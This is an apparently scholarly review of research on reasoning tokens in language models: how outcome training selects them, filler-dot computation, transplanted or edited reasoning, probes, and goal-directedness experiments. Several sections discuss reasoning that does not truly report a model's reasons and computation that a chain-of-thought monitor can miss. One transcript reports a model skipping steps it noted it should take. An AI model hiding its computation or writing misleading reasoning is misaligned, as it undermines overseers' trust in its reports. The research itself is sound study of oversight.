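Training can select a thought only if the starting policy acts better in some thinking states than in others, because otherwise no thought could satisfy the inequality. Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a row of ten positions, a goal at the far right, and two thinking states. The starting policy walks away from the goal in the bad state and towards it in the good one. After one round of policy iteration, an agent in the bad state switches to the good one and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it walks there directly if it is close but still thinks first if it is far away, and after ten rounds it never thinks.

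The agent learns to move without thinking first from positions near the goal, then from positions farther away, because skipping a thought saves time only if the agent can also move from the next position without thinking. Otherwise, the agent only delays the thought.

An agent that learns from samples also has to try the thought. Proposition 7 gives a condition under which thoughts reduce an upper bound on the "effective horizon", a measure of how hard a task is to learn by exploration. The condition is $p_c\, p_1 > p_0$, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are lower bounds on the chance of reaching the goal from the initial thinking state and from the better one, and $p_c$ is a lower bound on the chance of taking the thought that connects them. An agent that takes the thought 10 per cent of the time and then succeeds half the time meets the condition if it would otherwise succeed less than 5 per cent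 of the time.

### Partial sums and a gridworld

To find out whether language models start with useful thinking states, Hanna and Corrado asked 11 models to add five four-digit numbers. They tested each model on 1,000 problems without any working and 1,000 problems followed by working. For 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850, the working replaced the first two numbers with their sum, 8599, then added the third number, and so on until only 20018 + 6850 remained.

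Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 5 per cent of the problems without partial sums and 96 per cent of those with them. Every other model improved too. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 6.8 to 36.5 per cent, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 from 0 to 48.8 per cent. In the terms of Theorem 5, the partial sums lead to a thinking state of much higher value.

However, Hanna and Corrado wrote the partial sums themselves, all correctly, so the model only had the easier problem of adding the last two numbers. The test therefore shows that a good thinking state exists, but not how often a model would reach it through its own working, which might contain mistakes. They didn't follow the test with reinforcement learning, but they predict that it would lead these models to think more, and cite DeepSeek's results as an example.

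Discounting can also make guessing more rewarding than working through the problem. The working in the example contains 38 digits. If each digit were a token and $\gamma$ were 0.9 per token, a 96 per cent chance of success after the working would be worth less than 0.02, so the model would do better to guess, even if it were right only 5 per cent of the time.

In a second experiment, Hanna and Corrado trained agents on a five-by-five grid. An agent could move one square at a time or output "A", "B" or "C", which had no effect on the grid. They first trained a small transformer to imitate a player that kept changing its destination. The player headed for the bottom right corner whenever it output "A" and for the top left whenever it output "B". They then used REINFORCE to train the agent on a new task, visiting the bottom right corner and then the top left, with a reward of 1 for success and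 0 otherwise.

The pretrained agent learned the task much faster if it could output letters. Letters made up about 30 per cent of its outputs at first, then settled at about 15 per cent, or roughly two letters per episode. When Hanna and Corrado watched a trained agent, it output "A", went to the bottom right, output "B" and went to the top left. Agents without pretraining never learned the task, whether or not they could output letters.

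A pretrained agent that could only move also began to learn, though it took many more rounds. The researchers attributed this to the agent's tendency, after two or three moves down, to keep heading for the bottom right, much as it did after "A". An environment action can therefore steer the policy in the same way as a thought. A letter was easier to discover because it took one output instead of a particular series of moves.

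### Discounts at and just below 1

Proposition 4 assumes a discount factor below 1, but language model training usually doesn't discount. With $\gamma = 1$, skipping the thoughts gives the same value as taking them, so a policy can be optimal with or without them. The length limit lowers the value only of responses long enough to reach it.

Theorem 5 still holds if ties are broken in favor of the environment action. Policy iteration then selects a thought over acting only if the thought leads to a thinking state of strictly higher value. The average policy gradient update described earlier follows a weaker form of the same rule, in which a thought token gains probability only if the text it produces has a higher value than the average of the alternatives. But because delay carries no penalty, training also doesn't discourage a thought once it has become useless.

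Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when the discount is slightly below 1. Let $p$ be a policy's chance of success, $L$ the average length of its successful responses, and $\varepsilon = 1 - \gamma$. For small $\varepsilon$, the discounted value is approximately

$$J_\gamma \approx p\,\big(1 - \varepsilon (L - 1)\big).$$

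As $\varepsilon$ approaches 0, the best policy in a given class is the most accurate one, with ties going to the policy whose successful responses are shortest. If all the most accurate policies in the class produce thinking tokens, the best one does too.

A stronger discount can change this order of priorities. Suppose a model is right half the time when it answers immediately and 91 per cent of the time after 200 reasoning tokens. At $\gamma = 0.9999$ per token, reasoning is worth 0.89, compared with 0.5 for a direct answer. At $\gamma = 0.99$, reasoning is worth only 0.12, so the direct answer is better.

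Ayoub and his co-authors tested this by training four models with GRPO and discounting the reward for correctness by the number of reasoning tokens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still reasoned under the discount, but its responses were about a fifth shorter. On GSM8K, they averaged 170 tokens, against 218 without the discount, and accuracy was 91.1 per cent in both cases. On MATH, a harder benchmark, the average fell from 491 to 385 tokens and accuracy from 64.8 to 64.6 per cent.

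This doesn't establish that the remaining reasoning was necessary. The team chose the discount that shortened responses the most while matching the original accuracy in training. They also penalised rapid changes, because a model trained to shorten its responses can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. In a separate test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, stronger discounts shortened responses further but could reduce accuracy. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives one reason for this loss of accuracy. If a problem needs a longer chain than the discount effectively allows for, the model may never learn that the answer is worth reaching.

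### Problems that may need written steps

The proof of Proposition 4 also requires that the policy can do in one thinking state whatever it does in another. A table with a separate entry for every state can always do this, but a neural network may not be able to. Language models are transformers, which pass the text through the same number of layers to produce each token, however hard that token is to work out.

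*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Roughly, these are problems that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can solve however long the input is. Tracking how a long series of swaps rearranges five cups and deciding whether one point in a network of one-way streets can be reached from another are both probably outside this class, though this depends on standard, unproved conjectures about complexity.

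A chain of thought helps because the model can write down where it has got to and read this back. With the cups, it can write the new arrangement after each swap, so each token or two requires only a small computation. Merrill and Sabharwal prove how much this adds for an input of length $n$:

- **About $\log n$ steps** add little, if anything.
- **About $n$ steps** are enough to simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps track of a limited number of states. The cups are an example.
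- **A polynomial number of steps**, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, lets transformers solve exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The last two results assume a slightly modified transformer with an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which the network looks back at earlier text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, finds that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. Transformers with a chain of thought of unlimited length can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

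The proof that an optimal policy never thinks can fail for a real network on problems outside TC⁰. The proof replaces a series of thoughts with the action that follows them, but the network may be unable to compute that action without writing out the steps. Its best available policy may then include thinking, even when rewards are discounted. This fits bounded optimality, an idea of Russell and Wefald's described in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. An agent's program is bounded optimal if it is the best solution that the agent's architecture allows.

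These results concern inputs of unlimited length, and a large enough network could handle a given number of swaps in one pass. They also don't explain why the models failed on the bare problems in the addition test, because constant-depth circuits can add five numbers. Those failures reflect what the models had learned. More training might teach a model to do the whole sum internally, which would make its written partial sums unnecessary, as in Hanna and Corrado's row of ten positions.

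A model can also get more computation without writing more steps. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) describes a task that a constant-depth transformer can solve only with a chain of thought. A transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve it without one. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which add steps by running the same layers repeatedly instead of writing text. A discount on tokens would favour moving the reasoning into such loops, because they add computation without adding tokens that reduce the discounted reward.

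### Effects without foresight

A thought action can increase reward only by changing what the model does later. This is partly true by definition, since Hanna and Corrado define thought actions as earning no reward and leaving the environment unchanged. It is still informative because outcome training comes close to meeting that definition when a program checks only the answer.

Pretraining provides a target for every token, but outcome training provides none for thought tokens, which can instead gain probability through their consequences. The word "action" describes this process, which counts against the claim that it is only a label for a slot in the formalism. A deflationary reader can accept this and still deny that anything follows about goals. The description applies to what training favours, not to every token that remains, since useless thoughts can persist or spread along with useful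 habits.

The theorems don't require the agent to have foresight. Policy iteration compares the values of thinking states, but the agent doesn't need to represent those values or predict what a thought will lead to. Hanna and Corrado compare a thought to a step of policy improvement, but note that it involves no look-ahead search. In the gridworld, the agent already knew how to reach each corner, and "A" triggered the right behaviour. An agent could learn to produce "A" simply because doing so was followed by success, without any internal state representing the corner as a goal.

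Partial sums, by contrast, carry a result that the next step uses. The thought MDP treats both cues and calculations as changes from one thinking state to another, so its theorems apply equally to both. Whether a passage of reasoning is a cue or a calculation depends on whether its content matters to what follows.

The formalism isn't specific to language either. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) describes a classifier that revises its belief about the right label over several steps, with each belief becoming part of the input for the next step, and likens this to a thought MDP. Butlin argued that AlexNet was not an agent because the label it gave one picture had no effect on its next input. That reason doesn't apply to this classifier. Whether he should call it an agent depends on whether a system's record of its own thinking can count as its environment, and the same is true for a model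 reading its own reasoning.

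## Whether the written reasoning determines the answer

If reasoning tokens are a means to an answer, changing them should at least sometimes change the answer. The experiments on this seem to contradict one another. Some models do just as well when dots or irrelevant text replace their reasoning, while another often changes its answer after one added sentence. Much of the conflict disappears once we separate three claims:

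- **Causal influence:** the answer depends on the text that the model wrote before it.
- **Influence through meaning:** the answer depends on what that text means in ordinary language, and not just on its length or on a pattern that only the network can use.
- **True report:** the text describes what actually led the model to its answer.

Suppose a model writes that 17 × 4 is 68, adds this to 340 and answers 408. The line about 68 has causal influence if changing it can change the answer. It has influence through meaning if changing 68 to 58 makes the model answer 398, while changing "is 68" to "equals 68" makes no difference. It is a true report if the model got 408 by adding 68 to 340, rather than, for example, settling on 408 while reading the question.

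### Dots in place of reasoning

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) removes the meaning of a chain of thought by replacing it with dots. In its main task, 3SUM, a model receives a list of short numbers and must decide whether it contains three whose digits add up to a total ending in 0 in every column. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three numbers qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10.

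Pfau and his co-authors trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters from scratch on ten million examples. When the list contained twelve three-digit numbers, the version that produced dots before answering was right every time. The version that had to answer immediately was right 66 per cent of the time, which they describe as close to chance, even though it had trained for five times as long.

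The network still computes something at each dot. One layer can add up a pair of numbers at each dot's position, and the next can look for a third number that completes the pair. The network then checks whether there was a match at any dot. To test whether the network did such computation at the dots, the team froze all but the last attention layer and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98 per cent when the layer had 60 per cent of the dots.

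The models learned to compute over dots only under narrow conditions. Half of the training examples contained dots, and the other half contained written chains that added up every pair in a fixed order, so that no step needed the result of another. Models trained on dots alone scored about 71 per cent on lists of fourteen numbers, no better than when answering immediately. When later steps in the written chains depended on earlier ones, eight of nine models failed to benefit from the dots, and the ninth made little use of them. The steps in ordinary reasoning text mostly do depend on earlier ones, so a model is unlikely to learn to compute over dots from such text alone.

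Dots also cannot do everything that words can, because a dot is the same whatever the network computed and so passes no result to the next step. Pfau and colleagues point out that transformers with dots therefore stay inside TC⁰, like those that answer immediately. Dots are thus probably no substitute for written steps in tasks such as tracking cups through a long series of swaps.

Pfau and colleagues cite earlier tests in which filler gave Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 no advantage. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports modest gains in newer models when the prompt included five examples that contained filler. On 2-fact addition, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's score from 21.1 to 24.1 per cent, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3 to 35.6 per cent. Filler before the question didn't help, presumably because the network can't process a question before it appears.

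Dots can therefore affect the answer other than through their meaning. Writing a dot can have a positive advantage over answering at once but none over writing another meaningless symbol, because the benefit comes from the extra step rather than the choice of token.

### Search records for the wrong maze

Most reasoning models write their reasoning in sentences, which are hard to check for correctness. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem with a formal task in which a program can check each step. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 maps, each a 30-by-30 grid. Every training example contained a map, a record of how the A* algorithm searched it, and a path to the goal.

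A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance remaining. The search record shows when A* adds a cell to the list and when it finishes with one. Given a new map, the trained model had to write a search record and then a path.

A model trained on mazes without loops found a correct path through 79.9 per cent of new mazes of the same kind, and 97.7 per cent of those paths followed a valid record of reasoning. A model trained on cave-like maps with loops found a correct path 56.2 per cent of the time, and 81.1 per cent of those paths followed a valid record. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a valid record doesn't reliably predict a correct path, because if it did, every correct path would follow a valid record.

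This standard is demanding because one bad step invalidates the whole record. In a separate test on searches longer than any in training, only 51.8 per cent of the correct paths in the hardest group followed a valid record. Those searches ran to between 4,000 and 4,500 tokens, or roughly 850 steps at five tokens each. If each step independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of being valid, only 43 per cent of such records would be valid throughout. The 51.8 per cent figure alone also isn't enough to determine how well validity predicts success, because that depends on how often records are valid when the path is wrong.

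Another experiment shuffled the training data so that each map kept its correct path but was paired with the search record of a different map. The model therefore learned to write a plausible search of some other map before solving the one it was given. The table gives the percentage of correct paths on new maps of the same kind as the training maps, before and after further GRPO training that rewarded correct solutions.

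| Maps | Search records in training | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | Matching | 79.9 | 89.6 |
| Mazes without loops | Swapped | 83.3 | 99.5 |
| Caves | Matching | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Caves | Swapped | 89.1 | 98.5 |

A model trained on mazes and paths without search records solved only 10 per cent of the mazes. Learning to write a record therefore helped a great deal, even when the record was for the wrong maze. The irrelevant records may have helped as dots do, by giving the network more positions at which to compute.

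The result shows that a model can learn to benefit from text whose ordinary meaning is useless. It doesn't show that the models trained on matching records ignored what they wrote, because the experiment changed the training data rather than the text in the middle of a response. Two models can reach similar accuracy in different ways. A direct test would be to change a few cells in a matching record and check whether the path changes too.

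In a smaller training set, swapping a few records lowered accuracy, but swapping more eventually restored it. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than correctness. Another possibility is that a model can learn either to use the records or to do without their content, and that mixing swapped and unswapped records interferes with both.

GRPO made correct paths more common but did not consistently make the records more valid. The share of correct paths with valid records fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent in the cave model trained on matching records, but stayed at about 97 or 98 per cent in the corresponding maze model. One would expect this if an outcome reward favours valid steps only where they help. The result also limits how far one can generalise the earlier finding that such rewards made steps in school arithmetic more coherent.

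The checker may also reject useful text. It marks a record as invalid if the model finishes with a cell that it never added to the list, even if that cell lies on the correct path. If a model learned to leave out unnecessary steps, the checker could therefore mark more of its records as invalid even though they were just as informative. The swapped records are better evidence that the text doesn't need to be meaningful, because their content is unrelated to the map.

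### The case against calling tokens thoughts

Kambhampati's group, which ran the maze experiments, draws a broader conclusion from them in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), a position paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They accept that the tokens improve performance, but argue that people should stop assuming they can read the tokens and reliably learn how a model reached its answer.

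The paper excludes tool calls from its argument, because a search query or a line of code has to mean something to the system that receives it. It also allows for research into how intermediate tokens help the network. It does not rule out that reasoning text is sometimes interpretable, but claims that any such interpretability may be an accident of training on human writing.

Some of the supporting evidence comes from pretrained models. The group fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on question-answering data in which every final answer was correct. Models trained on incorrect intermediate steps outperformed those trained on correct ones. In another study, DeepSeek-R1's long traces were the most useful for training other models, but human participants rated them the least interpretable. The group also found that showing people a model's reasoning made them more likely to accept its wrong answers.

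DeepSeek described an "aha moment" in R1-Zero. A person who says "aha" may be signalling a sudden change in their state of mind, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a language model has no such internal state, and that the only difference on its next step is one more token in the context. That description of the mechanism is right, but it doesn't settle what the token indicates. The text already written determines the network's activations, which may reflect growing or falling confidence in an answer. Researchers can measure whether "aha" accompanies such a change.

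The group tentatively suggests instead that intermediate tokens are "prompt augmentations", text that a model adds to its own prompt because it makes a correct answer more likely. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati compares this to mumbling words to jog one's memory. On this view, the text does not report a line of reasoning, but it still influences the answer. That fits what defenders of the word "action" say a model does, at least in the sense that the words are selected for their effects.

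*State over Tokens* (2025) makes a related distinction between the reasoning text, which is what a person gets by reading the tokens as English, and the reasoning tokens, which carry the state of a computation from one run of the network to the next. A token could carry this state through its ordinary meaning, as "68" does in a sum, or through a code that a reader would miss. So the choice of tokens could still matter even if tests found no influence through ordinary meaning.

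Quanta Magazine connects the dispute to a 1976 warning by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. He complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then took the names as evidence of what the programs did. Researchers could make the same mistake with "action", whose formal definition implies nothing about purposes.

### Reasoning moved from one decision to another

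Experiments that alter the text while a trained model is responding test more directly whether the reasoning affects the answer. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, in a nine-by-nine grid where it had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step, the model saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, but not its earlier moves. It then wrote some reasoning before choosing left, right, up or down.

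The team first tracked when the model's preference settled. For 1,276 decisions, they cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points, added a fixed phrase that forced an answer, and recorded the probability of each move. The average probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. They defined commitment as the point after which the preferred move never changed, and the median commitment point was 49 per cent of the way through the reasoning.

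In 753 of these decisions, the team also found a sentence in which the model explicitly settled on its final move. The forced answers had stabilised before that sentence in all but one case, by a median of 523 tokens, so a person reading the text would often learn of the decision several hundred tokens late.

The later text may still matter. Commitment is judged in hindsight, and a preference that never changed might have changed if the model had written something else. The answer also wasn't necessarily fixed before the reasoning began, since the model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled.

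Okcu and colleagues tested the influence of the text by combining the grid from one decision with the opening of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. They used 396 such pairs and included the first 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the reasoning. Across the three lengths, the model assigned an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that went with the grid. With 90 per cent of the reasoning in place, the model's top choice matched the reasoning in 68.9 per cent of the mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5 per cent of control pairs where the grid and reasoning belonged together.

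This is strong evidence of causal influence, because the model mostly followed text about another situation even though it could still see the correct grid. The transplants are weaker evidence that this influence works through the text's meaning, since two long passages differ in many ways. Early reasoning in this task mostly restates the grid, so the model plausibly took its position from the transplanted text instead of the prompt.

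A second intervention better isolates the effect of meaning. At 240 points in the reasoning, the team added a sentence saying that the grid had been checked again and naming the model's second choice as the correct move. They compared it with a similar sentence that named no move. The analysis used the 201 cases in which the named move wasn't the one the model eventually made.

| Probability of the eventual move before the sentence | Switched to the named move |
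|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

The neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 per cent of all cases, so the effect came mainly from the added sentence's content about the move, not from the extra tokens. But the model could be repeating the last direction recommended in the text, without using any reason for it. Okcu and colleagues also forced an answer straight after the sentence, so the model could not recheck the grid and reject the suggestion.

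Edits to the network's internal activations had much less effect. From the activations for the last 12 or so tokens before the forced answer, the team could predict how decided the model was, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But adding a direction associated with a particular move to these activations produced that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations for those tokens at one layer with activations from another decision redirected 20.8 per cent of choices at the best layer tested.

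The activations matter as well as the text, because text can affect a move only by changing activations. A transplanted passage changes them at every layer and at many more than 12 positions. Okcu and colleagues accept that other edits might work, but their results show that information that can be read from activations can't always be used to control the model.

The belief-action gap in the title is the value that the model loses by making its actual move instead of the best one given its decoded beliefs. To decode those beliefs, the team trained probes, small classifiers that recover information from activations, to estimate where the model was, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They inferred from its moves how much it valued each situation. The mean gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first.

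The probes identified the exact location on unseen states 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning but only 13.1 per cent afterwards, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from a more accurate internal representation of the grid. The numbers depend on a weak estimate of value, though, since on unseen states the fitted model predicted only 45.2 per cent of the moves after reasoning.

In three cases, the model also walked into a wall even though it correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked in a separate query. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but they show why a model's correct statement about the world may not be one of the reasons for its choice.

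### Easy questions and hard ones

How early a model settles on an answer depends heavily on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first, MMLU, mostly tests recall across many subjects. The second, GPQA-Diamond, contains graduate-level science problems that usually take several steps.

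Boppana and colleagues tried to predict each model's final answer from its partial reasoning. They applied a probe to the model's activations, prompted the model to answer immediately, and had a second language model judge whether the text so far indicated an answer. If the probe succeeds long before the second model does, the answer can already be recovered from the activations, but the text does not yet reveal it. They call such reasoning performative.

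The measure was the difference between how quickly the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A value near zero means that the two rose together. The difference for R1 was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, and for gpt-oss it was 0.435 and 0.227. On one MMLU question about the phrase "New World Order", the probe gave R1's final answer a probability above 90 per cent from the start, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

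That passage reads like an open deliberation, so it is a poor report of how the model reached its answer. Text written after the model commits early to an answer may also have little effect on that answer. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 per cent and used the probe's answer, they kept 97 per cent of R1's MMLU accuracy and saved 68 per cent of the tokens. But on the harder questions, the answer gradually became recoverable as the reasoning progressed, which suggests that the written steps contributed to it.

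Boppana and colleagues also looked at the "aha" moments that Kambhampati's group dismisses. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence in R1's final answer stayed at 90 per cent or more throughout. About 2 per cent of the steps in those responses contained a realisation, a reconsideration or a change of approach, compared with 4.5 per cent in the others. Such phrases are more common when the model is less certain, so they are not merely decoration.

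However, they are only a rough sign of uncertainty and do not show precisely when a model changes its mind. The comparison is between whole responses, and a difficult question could both lower the model's confidence and make it write "wait" more often. Within responses, the results were mixed. R1's reconsiderations on MMLU tended to follow shifts in the probe, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and in gpt-oss the phrases seemed to come before the shifts. Changing the window size or the threshold for a shift changed the pattern substantially.

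### Which sentences matter

Some sentences in a chain of thought may have no effect on the answer, even when the chain as a whole does. Quanta Magazine reports that a 2025 study of open reasoning models by Weiyan Shi and colleagues found that 30 to 60 per cent of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on answers to maths questions. Removing half of the steps hardly reduced performance. One would expect this if outcome training without a length penalty leaves useless text in place.

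Resampling can find the reasoning steps that do affect the answer. An experimenter returns to a point in the reasoning, lets the model write a different sentence and continue to an answer, and repeats this many times. If replacing a sentence changes the answers a great deal, that sentence was important. Boppana and colleagues cite *Thought Anchors*, a 2025 paper by Paul Bogdan and colleagues, for identifying causally important sentences.

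Resampling is closely related to the advantage in reinforcement learning. In the earlier example of "wait" and "so" after a wrong product, enough resampling would give the success rate after each word, and the difference between the two rates is the effect of writing one word instead of the other. Resampling also uses alternatives that the model would write, whereas a transplant may give the model text that it would never have produced.

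A small effect under resampling doesn't prove that a sentence's content is unused. If the experimenter removes "17 × 4 is 68", the model may work out the product again in the next sentence and reach the same answer. The answer would still depend on the product, though not on that particular sentence. Removing every statement of the product, or replacing them all with a false one, would test something different. Boppana and colleagues also note that resampling can take too much compute to be practical for very large models with long chains of thought.

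### A means that is not a true report

Someone who wants to avoid missing trains might set a clock ten minutes fast. The clock serves its purpose even though it shows the wrong time, but it works only because its owner reads it as a time. A knot in a handkerchief can also remind its owner to do something, without describing anything. Whether either of them works is a separate question from whether it is accurate.

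Reasoning text can affect an answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. Dots can help even though they describe nothing. In the loan experiment, the sentences that played down a Canadian applicant's deficit influenced the answer, probably through their meaning, but they weren't true reports of why the model favoured the applicant. A model could also settle on an answer and then write an accurate account of its reasons that has no effect on that answer.

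These properties don't always occur together because outcome training favours a sentence for helping the model reach a right answer, whether or not the sentence describes the model's computation. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, Boppana and colleagues argue that the training objective rewards communication at most as a means to a right answer. Staying relevant and avoiding falsehood often help the model get the answer right, but being brief or disclosing an early conclusion does not. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to describe their reasoning faithfully.

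Reasoning tokens can therefore be described as selected for their effects even if they aren't true reports. If some tokens had no causal influence, that would count against the description, but only for those tokens. Much of the text on an easy question can fairly be called habit, but on a hard question or in the grid world, the text affects the outcome too much for all of it to be habit.

These distinctions also matter for oversight. Kambhampati and colleagues advise people to verify answers instead of trusting the reasoning, which is sensible where verification is possible. But a monitor can sometimes learn from the reasoning even when it isn't a complete and honest account of the model's reasons. If a task is hard enough that the model has to write down its intermediate results, and what it does next depends on their meaning, those results are informative even if the model omits why it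 chose that approach. Pfau and colleagues' experiments with dots show that such a monitor can miss some computation entirely, although the models had to learn that computation from unusually well-suited examples.

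## Whether models adjust their reasoning to a goal

Reasoning text can affect an answer even if the model writes it out of habit. If the text serves a goal, the model should write something different when the goal changes or when a step goes wrong. Researchers have much better evidence about this adaptation than about whether the network represents a goal.

### Moving the goal

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest test of both. It used gpt-oss-20b, the model whose reasoning Okcu and colleagues moved between decisions, on a similar task. The model saw a whole grid as text and chose one move at a time until it reached a goal square. It tried each of 300 grids ten times. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open floors to mazes without loops.

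The model chose an optimal move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Walls made more difference than grid size. Every move was optimal on open floors, but only 66.6 per cent were optimal in the mazes.

The team then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected performance. The swap is a simple test of adaptation, because the walls stay in place while the destination moves to the other end of the route. A model that had only learned to move towards one corner would have failed it. But the result establishes only that a frozen model can adapt to a new destination shown in its prompt.

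In another set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. When the team removed the door but left the key, the model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Because the model usually left the key alone when there was no door to open, the key was mostly a means by Kenton and colleagues' check for separating means from ends.

The key still affected the model's moves. In the grids without a door, the model made few non-optimal moves, but 75 per cent of them went towards the key. In a third set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time and reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in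 many games. One would expect this from imitation, but not from a goal of reaching the square.

### A map inside the network

The team trained probes on activations from just before the model began to reason, to look for internal states behind these moves. Given a square's coordinates, each probe predicted what was there, such as a wall or the goal. A small neural network was right for about 70 per cent of squares, and a linear probe did much worse. The positions the network predicted for the model and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

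Before each move, Arghal and colleagues decoded the map and worked out which moves would be optimal if the map were correct. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

There are two reasons to be cautious about that figure. First, it is an average over grid sizes, and the share was lowest where mistakes were most common. On grids with few walls, 5.5 per cent of moves were wrong, and 88.4 per cent of the wrong moves fitted the decoded map. In the mazes, a third of moves were wrong, and 37.4 per cent of those fitted. Second, some wrong moves would fit by chance, because a decoded map that misplaces the model by one square changes which moves are optimal, and on open ground two of the four directions are often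 equally good.

The decoded map also explains the model's moves less well than the real grid does. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5 per cent of moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9 per cent on the real one. The probe presumably recovers an imprecise version of whatever the model uses. When the team allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, more moves were optimal on the decoded maps than on the real grid, but extra candidates make it easier for any move to count as optimal.

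A second kind of probe predicted the next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing, though random guessing is a weak baseline here because paths often run straight for several squares. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent during reasoning. Arghal and colleagues interpret these changes as a shift from a broad picture of the grid towards the choice of the next move.

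These findings don't yet show that the model represents a goal, because a model asked only to describe the grid would also need to encode where the goal square is. The study would also need to show that the model uses this information to choose its moves. The team tested this by replacing activations with those from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different position. The model's choices changed only when the team replaced activations at every layer at once, either for the tokens of the grid itself or for the token just before the move. Replacing everything the network has computed about the grid is close to editing the prompt, so it doesn't isolate an internal state that works as a goal. The study also covers only one model and doesn't compare it with a version from before reinforcement learning.

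### Ability left unused

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{capable}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]},$$

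where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's return on the task, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the return from random choices, and $R_{\text{capable}}$ is the return the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means no better than chance.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10 per cent. With five blocks, a random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best pair makes one of 17.5 cm. To find out what a model is capable of, the team asks it separately to estimate the height of one block and simulates the towers it would build with errors of that size. If the simulation gives 17.25 cm and the model's real towers average 16.5 cm, its score is 1.5 ÷ 2.25, or 0.67. (The last two heights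 are invented.)

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025 and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, correctly noted in its chain of thought that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking them.

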